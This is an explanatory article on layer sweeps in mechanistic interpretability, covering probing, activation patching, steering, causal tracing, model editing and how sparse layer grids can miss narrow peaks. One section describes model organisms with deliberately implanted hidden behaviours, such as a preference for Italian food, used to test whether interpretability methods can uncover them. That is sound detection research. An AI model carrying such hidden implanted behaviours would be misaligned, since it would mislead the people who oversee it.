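# Layer sweeps in mechanistic interpretability: choosing which layers to test, and why effects often peak at mid depth

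## What a layer sweep is

In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, a layer sweep repeats one measurement, or one intervention on a network's internal state, at many layers, one at a time, with everything else held fixed. A plot of the results against layer is called the depth profile. It indicates how readable some piece of information is at each layer, or how strongly a change there alters the output.

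Most layer sweeps are a step towards another goal, such as detecting false statements from a language model's internal state or changing the model's behaviour by editing that state. Researchers have to choose a layer for this, and they seldom have a good reason in advance to prefer one. Anyone who later relies on the result has to judge whether it would have been different a few layers earlier or later.

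### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, or long list of numbers, called an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of this stack that much interpretability research now uses. Each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that one running vector continues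 at every token position from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running vector is the residual stream. If h(l) is its value on entry to block l, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

where attention works from h(l), and the MLP works from h(l) with the attention output already added. (Both parts usually rescale their input first, a step that leaves the stream itself alone.) It follows that the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the blocks below have added. After the last block a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

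Layer sweeps depend on the residual stream vector having the same length at every layer. In the largest GPT-2 model, this vector holds 1,600 numbers at each token position, from before the first block to after the 48th. At any layer, researchers can therefore apply a classifier that takes 1,600 inputs, swap the vector for another, or add something to it.

The vectors at different layers have the same number of entries, but they do not necessarily use the same coordinates. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, points out that a network could in principle rotate the vector arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes. The post gives two reasons why this mostly does not happen. Every connection has the form x + f(x), which makes it easy to learn to leave the vector unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights,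 favours many small changes over a few big ones. Coordinates can still shift, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes "representational drift", in which different layers may represent the same feature differently. The vectors' magnitudes also tend to grow with depth, which complicates comparing interventions across layers. For such reasons, a researcher normally uses the same procedure throughout the sweep but fits a new classifier or direction at each layer.

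The additive form also affects how to read a depth profile. Elhage and colleagues note that what one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it. Information that a classifier finds at layer 20 may therefore have entered the stream at layer 8.

### Four tests on one pair of sentences

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth inside LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They used statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," which is false but becomes true if Toronto replaces Chicago. The LLaMA-2 models are now old, but the example is still a good illustration of the four tests that researchers most often sweep across layers.

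Probing means training a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to read a property from the activations of one layer. Here the input would be the residual stream h at the full stop of each sentence, for many true and false statements, and the probe would be a direction w whose dot product with h is higher for the true ones. One direction that takes little compute to find is the mean difference, which is the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and guessing scores 0.5. A high score shows that the layer contains the information in a form the probe can read, but probing alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

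Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a statement about Chicago and the words "This statement is:". They saved the residual stream from a version of the prompt that named Toronto instead, then ran the Chicago version repeatedly, each time replacing the stream at one token position and layer with the saved Toronto value. After each swap they recorded the model's log probability for TRUE minus its log probability for FALSE. Swaps had a large effect in three clusters of positions and layers. One was over the city name, one was over the end of the statement and its punctuation, and one was over the end of the prompt, where the vector already encodes the answer. They then looked for a representation of truth in the cluster at the end of the statement.

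The swap can also go in the other direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one to find which ones restore the original behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to find which ones break it. Causal tracing, a well-known related method, is a form of denoising.

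Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses a simple form, which replaces the state h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a difference between activations on two kinds of prompt and α is the steering strength. For the Chicago sentence, v would be the mean difference between activations on true and false statements, and steering would succeed if the model now labeled the sentence TRUE.

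Marks and Tegmark tried this with directions they had computed from city statements and applied to statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. In LLaMA-2-13B the mean difference scored 0.77. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So a direction can be good for reading and poor for steering, and a sweep of one kind is weak evidence about the other. (Marks and Tegmark added the vector throughout the cluster they had found. A sweep would add it at one layer at a time.)

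The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. In the cluster at the end of the truth prompt, the top candidates are tokens such as "true", "True" and "TRUE". The method assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the readout can be nonsense when that is false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open model families. The paper instead fits a small correction at each layer.

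### Early layer-by-layer work

Researchers were comparing layers this way before large chat models existed. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT, a Google text encoder, for eight kinds of linguistic information. They gave their probes a weighted mixture of layers to see which layers received the most weight, and separately added layers one at a time to see how much each raised the score. Both measures gave the same order from low layers to high: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). This order is an average, and individual sentences can differ. For a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role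 was clear. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual model, but also found that information is more spread out across layers than the peak at any one layer suggests. The logit lens, introduced the same year and applied to GPT-2, showed early layers producing nonsense or shallow guesses, and a "pretty good guess" at the next token forming somewhere in the middle. To save space, nostalgebraist plotted only every other layer.

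### Layer numbers and relative depth

"Layer 14" is ambiguous because the two libraries that many interpretability researchers use number the residual stream differently. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a model can return a list of hidden states with one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer, so entry 0 is the embedding. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* counts blocks from 0 and has separate names for the stream entering a block and the stream leaving it. For a model with 32 layers, the correspondence is as follows.

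| Point in the residual stream | Hugging Face | TransformerLens | Blocks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any block | entry 0 | blocks.0.hook_in | 0 of 32 |
| After the 14th block | entry 14 | blocks.13.hook_out | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| After the 15th block | entry 15 | blocks.14.hook_out | 15 of 32 (47%) |

"After layer 14" can therefore mean either of the last two rows. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by stating whether it counts layers from 0 or 1 and whether it reads the stream before or after the block. Someone who extracts a steering vector under one convention and adds it under the other will be off by one layer, and the code won't raise an error.

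Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, lets researchers compare layers across models of different sizes. Layer 37 of 62 is at a relative depth of 37/62, or about 60%. Multiplying that fraction by another model's layer count and rounding gives the matching layer, which is layer 19 in a 32-layer model and layer 29 in a 48-layer one. An error of one layer changes the relative depth by less than 2 percentage points in the 62-layer model and by about 8 in a 12-layer one.

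Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, matched three current models by relative depth. They used layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, all at a relative depth of 0.44. They count layers from 0 and read the residual stream after the block, so 15 blocks have run at layer 14. Counting completed blocks would put layer 14 of 32 at 0.47 instead. Either figure is defensible as long as researchers state which one they are using.

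Some evidence suggests that layers in different models should be matched by relative depth. Tenney and colleagues found that a given linguistic task was handled at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, but those are two sizes of one model. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering toward truthful answers worked best at layer 10 in LLaMA and layer 14 in Qwen, although both have 32 layers. Relative depth is a reasonable first guess for where to look in a new model, but it can be wrong by several layers.

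### Which layers to test, and why the middle

A layer sweep may test every layer or only some of them, and a sweep that skips layers can miss the one where the effect is largest. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) includes a search over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders (trained dictionaries that split one layer's activations into many features), reports its interpretability scores at about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of depth. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths, and their figures for Gemma show how much the spacing can matter. The steering vector for truthfulness raised the log-likelihood of the true answer, relative to the best false one, by 0.56 at layer 21, 0.38 at layer 24 and only 0.05 at layer 27. A sweep at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the depth would have returned 0.13, 0.38 and 0.03, locating the right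 region but understating the peak by about a third.

The same sweep also raises the question of why the best layer is so often in the middle. In all three models, truthfulness steering peaked between about 30 and 45% of depth and lost most of its effect well before the last layer. Probe AUROC, by contrast, varied by at most 0.04 for each model and concept from three eighths of the depth upward, so probes could still read truthfulness in layers where steering it had almost stopped working. The middle is not always best for steering, however. For sentiment in Qwen, the effect was largest at layer 28 of 32, the deepest layer tested.

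Effects may peak at mid depth because layers at different depths represent different things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a refined version of the logit lens to read the residual stream at each layer. The readouts were noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they showed the predicted next token. The concepts a researcher would want to steer appeared mostly in the layers between. The peak may also come partly from how the experimenter sets the steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker set it separately at each layer, and in LLaMA the resulting steering disturbed unrelated text about fifteen times as much at layer 28 as at layer 4.

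## Choosing what to measure at each layer

Probing, patching and steering can each give a different depth profile for the same concept in the same model. A claim that some layer is "best" therefore means little without the measurement used, and often the token position and scoring rule as well.

### Reading and steering the same two concepts

Sadeghi and Becker ran both probing and steering at ten depths in all three models, from 1/8 to 7/8 of the way through the layers. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. They used 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment, half of them positive.

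For probing, they read the residual stream at the last token of each text and computed a small family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is a matrix describing how the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher sets. A very large λ gives nearly the same direction as the mean difference. A smaller λ gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class differ a lot, which can make the direction a better classifier. The probing score at each layer is the held-out AUROC of the best direction in the family.

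To steer the model, they added the mean difference. They scored truthfulness as before, by the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. To score sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

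A harder push changes more, including things unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured how much each push altered the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = (1/|N|) Σ KL( p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x) ), summed over the sentences x in N

N is the set of neutral sentences, p₀ is the model's next-token distribution after sentence x without steering, and p_T is the distribution with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p₀ ‖ p_T) is the average of log(p₀/p_T) over tokens, weighted by p₀. It is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. At each layer, all directions were compared at one fixed value of K, so that no direction could score higher just by disrupting the model more.

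Probing, as already noted, hardly depended on depth from 3/8 of the way up. LLaMA's AUROC for truthfulness was 0.886 at layer 4, 0.958 at layer 12 and still 0.937 at layer 28. The steering results looked quite different:

| Relative depth | Truth, LLaMA | Truth, Qwen | Truth, Gemma | Sentiment, LLaMA | Sentiment, Qwen | Sentiment, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.016 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
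| 0.25 | 0.309 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.086 |
| 0.3125 | 0.455 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.253 |
| 0.375 | 0.427 | 0.308 | 0.368 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.515 |
| 0.4375 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.849 | 0.589 | 0.732 |
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.562 | 0.381 | 1.109 | 0.668 | 0.967 |
| 0.5625 | 0.117 | 0.289 | 0.046 | 1.065 | 1.050 | 0.931 |
| 0.625 | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.047 | 1.097 | 1.041 | 0.772 |
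| 0.75 | 0.041 | 0.096 | 0.030 | 0.974 | 1.266 | 0.627 |
| 0.875 | 0.011 | 0.136 | 0.033 | 1.135 | 1.359 | 0.564 |

(The two concepts have different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable between them.)

Truthfulness steering has a narrow peak. In Gemma, moving from layer 21 to layer 27 reduces the effect by more than 90%, while the probe's AUROC only falls from 0.968 to 0.964. The effect of sentiment steering, by contrast, levels off from half depth in LLaMA and is still rising at the deepest layer tested in Qwen. Only Gemma has a clear mid-depth peak for sentiment, and more than half of that effect remains at 7/8 of the depth. Someone who used sentiment to choose a steering layer for Qwen would pick layer 28, where truthfulness steering has less than a quarter of its best effect.

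The scoring rules may explain part of this. The sentiment score depends only on the next word, so an intervention at a late layer can raise it almost directly by making positive words more likely. The truthfulness score compares whole answers, and no fixed set of words makes an answer true, so making particular words more likely would probably help less.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that the side effect, K, is fixed only within a layer. At each layer they set K to the disturbance that the mean difference vector caused at a standard strength, which was one tenth of the length of the residual stream vector (one hundredth in Gemma). This is why disturbance rose fifteenfold across layers in LLaMA, as already noted. The rise makes the late collapse of truthfulness steering more convincing, because steering had almost no effect in the late layers even though K was larger there. The sentiment curves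 are harder to interpret, because the growing disturbance may account for some of their rise. The exact position of the truthfulness peak is also uncertain, since at equal K the earlier layers would have received a stronger push.

Probing and steering also work best with different directions. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best pointed more towards the mean difference than the directions that classified best. In an extreme case, Gemma's layer 21, the mean difference separates true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.596, not far above guessing, yet steering with it works best at that layer. A researcher who screened layers with the mean difference as a probe could easily have discarded layer 21.

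### Readable information that the model may not use

Probing and steering can have different profiles across layers. A probe can still detect a property many layers after the model last uses it, because the information can persist in the residual stream. Steering works only if later blocks still respond to the added vector.

In very small models, researchers can directly test whether the model uses the information that probes can read. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Probes could read two other properties from the residual stream: how many brackets were open, and how far apart two tokens were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions that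 encoded these properties had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random attention link.

Sharma and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the important step happens. Performance did not recover at all when they restored clean activations before the second layer's attention, but it recovered fully when they restored them afterward. This located the step in the second layer's attention, which probing could not have done.

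However, the models do use at least some of the readable information. When the researchers intervened on the inputs used to compute attention weights, they found that the same directions contributed. The results show that how easily information can be read from a model may not match how much the model uses it. But these models have only two layers and a single attention head, so the results don't show how often this happens in a large language model.

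### Causal tracing, step by step

The best-known patching sweep on language models is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts. The method needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves the activations at every token and layer.
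2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and the model will usually no longer predict "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved clean activation at one token and one layer. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

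The score for that token and layer is the indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle, corrupted with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of scores, in which each row is a depth profile for one token position. Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 points.

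The grid had a second region of strong effects in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. This is expected, because the model is about to output its answer there. With the same model, method and facts, a sweep peaks about a third of the way up at the subject's last token and near the top at the final token. Any statement about where patching works best therefore has to specify the token position.

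Meng and colleagues also patched the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the subject's last token, patching the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

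### Window width and other choices that move the peak

A single MLP adds only a little to the residual stream, so restoring one at a time often has a small effect. Meng and colleagues instead restored a window of neighbouring MLP layers and plotted the joint effect at the window's centre. Later work often uses windows of five or ten layers. In a 48-layer model, a window of ten covers about a fifth of the depth, so a peak at layer 15 reflects the joint effect of restoring roughly layers 10 to 20.

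Wide windows also make the peak taller. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment, restoring each MLP layer separately and adding up the effects of the layers in each window. This sum would match the effect of restoring the whole window at once if the layers acted independently, but the peak from restoring the whole window was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

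Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring single layers. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from flowing through the window, or neighbouring layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them performs alone. Under the second explanation the effect is real, but it can be attributed only to the window as a whole. They recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

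How a researcher corrupts the prompt matters at least as much. Instead of adding noise, they can swap the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda did this for 145 pairs of facts and found that the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window widths, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by producing activations unlike any that occurred in training. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

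The choice of metric also affects how important each token appears. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens, measured by the probability of the correct answer. The ratio was 1.22 when measured by the difference in logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) between the correct answer and the answer for the swapped-in subject. They recommend swapping and the logit difference as defaults. One reason for using the logit difference is that probability cannot fall below zero, so when the corrupted run already gives the correct answer almost no probability, measuring probability can miss components that work against that answer.

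### The traced layer and the layer to edit

Causal tracing became influential partly because it seemed to show where to edit a model. Meng and colleagues based an editing method on it, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table that maps a vector k, representing the subject, to a vector v, encoding a fact about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a v that leads to the answer "Paris", then changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. The researcher has to choose which layer's W to change, and the layer where the traced effect peaked was the obvious candidate.

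Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this guide one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing, then edited the fact at nine different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest gain possible:

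rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A larger tracing effect at a layer generally did not predict a better edit there. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Edits at layers 4 to 9 successfully changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

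A ceiling effect probably explains part of this gap. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for a tracing score to predict. But the conclusion also holds where scores are further from the ceiling. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those conditions, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. It added most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly when the subject in the prompt was noised.

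"Does Localization Inform Editing?" proposes that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The model happens to store a fact in certain layers, but many others could hold it just as well. On this view, causal tracing can correctly locate information during a normal run without helping researchers decide where to intervene.

Later research has mostly supported the warning. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats causal tracing as an unreliable guide to which layer to edit, and proposes choosing the layer from the gradients for the old and new facts instead. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the layer traced for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris was 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This example covers only one fact and three prompts, and the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, but it is a good reason not to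 trust a trace to within one layer.

Researchers still choose editing layers this way. *Moir* (2026), for example, traces six models and in each one edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the traced peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. A layer chosen by tracing the base model may therefore be the wrong one to edit in the chat model.

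The best evidence for tracing comes from other kinds of model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with a full sweep of edits in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The two profiles had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream worked over a much broader range of layers than tracing identified.

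The LLaDA result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues because its correlation of 0.98 compares profiles across layers, while their −0.13 compares individual facts at one layer. An average trace can help find a good region for editing even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. GPT-J's default edit layer, layer 6, came from averaged traces and works very well.

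Tracing may not be much better than a crude rule even for finding the right region of layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers in Gemma 3. The traced layers were less than half a point better on three of five measures, about four points better on a fourth, and two points worse on the fifth. An average trace is a reasonable way to narrow the range of layers, but a sweep of the edit itself is the only direct way to find the best one.

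### Different best layers for different implanted behaviours

The previous comparisons concern facts and concepts that models learn in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours they had implanted themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. Models with implanted behaviours are called model organisms, and researchers use them to test whether interpretability methods can uncover a hidden behaviour. One set of models preferred Italian food, and another brought up submarines whenever the topic was military.

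The base model, OLMo2-1B, has 16 layers, and the comparison covers layers 7, 14 and 15, counted from 0. For steering, Szablewski and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original, then added it to the model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated prompts. They gave a second language model the answers with and without steering and had it guess the implanted behaviour. A third model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

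Steering was considerably more revealing at layer 7, the middle of the model, than at the two late layers for the Italian food preference, but less revealing there for the submarine behaviour. The model, method and scoring were the same, so a layer chosen using one behaviour would have been a poor choice for the other. The comparison covered only three layers, two of them adjacent, so it cannot show where either effect peaks.

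They also applied the logit lens to the same activation differences and measured the probability it gave to words related to the behaviour. This usually worked much better late in the model. In one version of the submarine model, the related words received 0.04% of the probability at layer 7, 0.3% at layer 14 and 69% at layer 15. Some Italian food models showed the reverse, with up to 2.4% at layer 7 and almost nothing at layer 15, but the layer 7 figures were no higher than the noise level Szablewski and colleagues had estimated.

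We would expect the logit lens to peak late whatever the behaviour, because it assumes that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates. A weak result in the middle of a model can therefore mean that the information is absent, or that it is there in a form the logit lens cannot decode. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, did not show this pattern. They worked well at both layer 7 and layer 14, and although results often differed greatly between the two, neither layer was consistently better.

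### Matching the measurement to the question

Researchers should choose a measurement based on what they want to do with the layer. If they are building a monitor that only has to detect a property, they need a probing sweep, and they can probably use any of a wide range of layers. If they want to change a behaviour, they need to intervene at each layer and measure the effect on that behaviour.

| Research question | Measurement to sweep | Main limit |
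|---|---|---|
| At which layers can a classifier detect the property? | Held-out AUROC of a probe fitted at each layer | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Does the model rely on what the probe reads? | Change in behaviour after removing the probe's direction, compared with removing a random one | The information may survive in other directions or at other tokens |
| Where does the model carry the information behind its answer? | Activation patching between paired prompts, one layer at a time, at a stated token position | The peak depends on the corruption, the score and the window width |
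| Where does adding a vector change behaviour most? | Steering effect on the target behaviour, with the side effect on neutral text | The best layer can differ between behaviours |
| Which layer's weights should an edit change? | Success of the edit itself at each layer, including on reworded prompts and unrelated facts | Many layers may work about equally well |
| When does the model's next-token prediction take shape? | Logit lens, or a version corrected for each layer | The uncorrected version favours late layers |

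## Choosing how many layers to sample and how far apart

When probing, researchers usually have little reason to skip layers unless storage runs short. A single pass through the model computes the residual stream at every layer, so they can save all of these activations at once, and fitting a probe to each layer takes little compute.

Steering and patching change the computation, so each layer needs at least one run of its own. Sadeghi and Becker tried six directions at six strengths at each of their ten depths, for a total of 360 settings per model and concept. They had already cut the directions from fourteen to six to keep the computing time manageable. Testing all 48 layers of Gemma this way would have taken 1,728 settings per concept. Most researchers skip layers because such sweeps take so much computing time, so it helps to know what they are likely to miss.

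### What a sparse grid misses

Suppose the effect has a single triangular peak that falls to zero w layers either side of its top, and the sweep tests every s-th layer. The nearest tested layer is at most s/2 layers from the top. It is s/4 away on average, if the top is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tested layers. Each layer of distance costs 1/w of the height. As long as s is at most 2w, the best tested layer therefore recovers these shares of the true peak:

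worst case: 1 − s/(2w)

average: 1 − s/(4w)

If s is larger than 2w, the whole peak can fit between two tested layers, and the sweep misses it with probability 1 − 2w/s. The figures below are for a peak with w = 6 in an 80-layer model.

| Spacing s | Layers tested | Average share recovered | Worst case | Chance of missing the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| 5 | 16 | 79% | 58% | 0% |
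| 8 | 10 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 30% | 0% | 40% |

At a spacing of 10 layers, the sweep may measure anywhere from 17% to 100% of a peak's true height. Two behaviours with identical peaks could then appear to differ sixfold only because one peak falls on a tested layer.

The formulas treat depth as continuous, so they slightly underestimate the share recovered at small spacings. If the peak falls exactly on a layer and the spacing is 5, the nearest tested layer is at most 2 layers away, so the worst case is 67%. Real peaks also tend to be rounder than a triangle. For a parabola that reaches zero at the same distance w, the average share recovered is 1 − s²/(12w²), or 94% at a spacing of 5 and 77% at a spacing of 10.

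A triangular peak is exactly w layers wide at half its height, so testing every w layers guarantees a measurement of at least half the peak height, and three quarters of it on average. However, researchers don't know w before running the sweep.

### Thinning out a published sweep

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results give some idea of how wide real steering peaks are and how much a sparser sweep would have missed. The table shows the largest effect that each choice of layers would have found, with its layer in brackets.

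| Depths tested | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten published depths | 0.455 (10) | 0.600 (14) | 0.561 (21) |
| Seven depths, 0.125 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125 | 0.427 (12) | 0.562 (16) | 0.381 (24) |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.309 (8) | 0.562 (16) | 0.381 (24) |
| 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 | 0.427 (12) | 0.308 (12) | 0.368 (18) |

Sampling only three depths lowers the measured peak by about a third for LLaMA, as it does for Gemma, but by only 6% for Qwen. LLaMA's apparent peak also moves earlier, to the first depth tested. The measured effect would then decline from the start of the sweep, and a reader could easily conclude that the real peak was even earlier.

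Testing more layers does not always help. Increasing the number from three to seven does not change Gemma's best result, because the model's peak at layer 21 lies halfway between two of the tested layers, 18 and 24.

The last row uses the same spacing as the row above it, shifted by an eighth of the depth. The shifted grid misses almost half of Qwen's peak effect. It also reverses the order of the models, which in the full data runs from Qwen, with the largest effect, to LLaMA, with the smallest. (The three models are not strictly comparable, because each has its own limit on side effects.) A comparison between models on a shared sparse grid can depend mostly on where the grid falls.

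Interpolating between the published depths, we estimate that the truthfulness peaks are about 8 layers wide at half height in LLaMA, 6 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma, or between a fifth and a little over a quarter of each model's depth. For Gemma, the triangular formula with w = 9 and a spacing of 12 layers predicts an average recovery of 67%, and the last two grids in the table recover 68% and 66%. If widths scaled with depth, an 80-layer model would have peaks about 16 layers wide and the earlier example with w = 6 would be pessimistic, but three models and one concept are not enough to establish that widths scale this way.

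The ten-depth sweep itself skips layers. Around mid depth it tests every second layer in LLaMA and Qwen and every third in Gemma, and the gaps double towards both ends. In Qwen the effect nearly doubles between layers 12 and 14, and the sweep skips layers 13 and 15. If the peaks are triangular and as wide as we estimate, the published maxima are below the true ones by less than a tenth on average and by about a sixth at worst. The sweep could miss a spike only one layer wide.

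Sampling only a few layers loses little when an effect is spread across many layers, as it is for sentiment. Testing relative depths 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 recovers 98% of the largest published sentiment effect in LLaMA, 93% in Qwen and all of it in Gemma.

### From a coarse sweep to a fine one

When peaks may be narrow, a coarse sweep followed by a fine one usually takes fewer runs than testing every layer. In an 80-layer model, a researcher could first test every 8th layer, which takes 10 runs, and then test the seven skipped layers on each side of the best one. The total is 24 runs instead of 80.

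For a model with L layers and a first spacing of s, the cost is roughly

L/s + 2(s − 1)

The number of runs is smallest when s is near √(L/2), which is about 6 for 80 layers, but it changes little around that point. Testing every 5th layer and then the 8 layers around the best one also takes 24 runs. This is the better choice because the first pass recovers an average of 79% of a peak with w = 6 instead of 67%, and at worst 58% instead of 33%.

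The first pass can understate a peak's height as long as the peak still stands out, but when there are two peaks, the larger one can be missed. Suppose an 80-layer model has a broad peak of height 0.6 at layer 28, with w = 16, and a narrow one of height 1.0 at layer 56, with w = 6. A first pass over layers 4, 12, 20 and so on tests layer 28 exactly and finds 0.6. The closest tested layers to the narrow peak are 52 and 60, where the effect is only 0.33. The second pass then covers layers 21 to 35, finds a maximum of 0.6, and misses the larger peak. Testing every 5th layer would have avoided this, because some tested layer would lie within 2 layers of the narrow peak and show an effect of at least 0.67.

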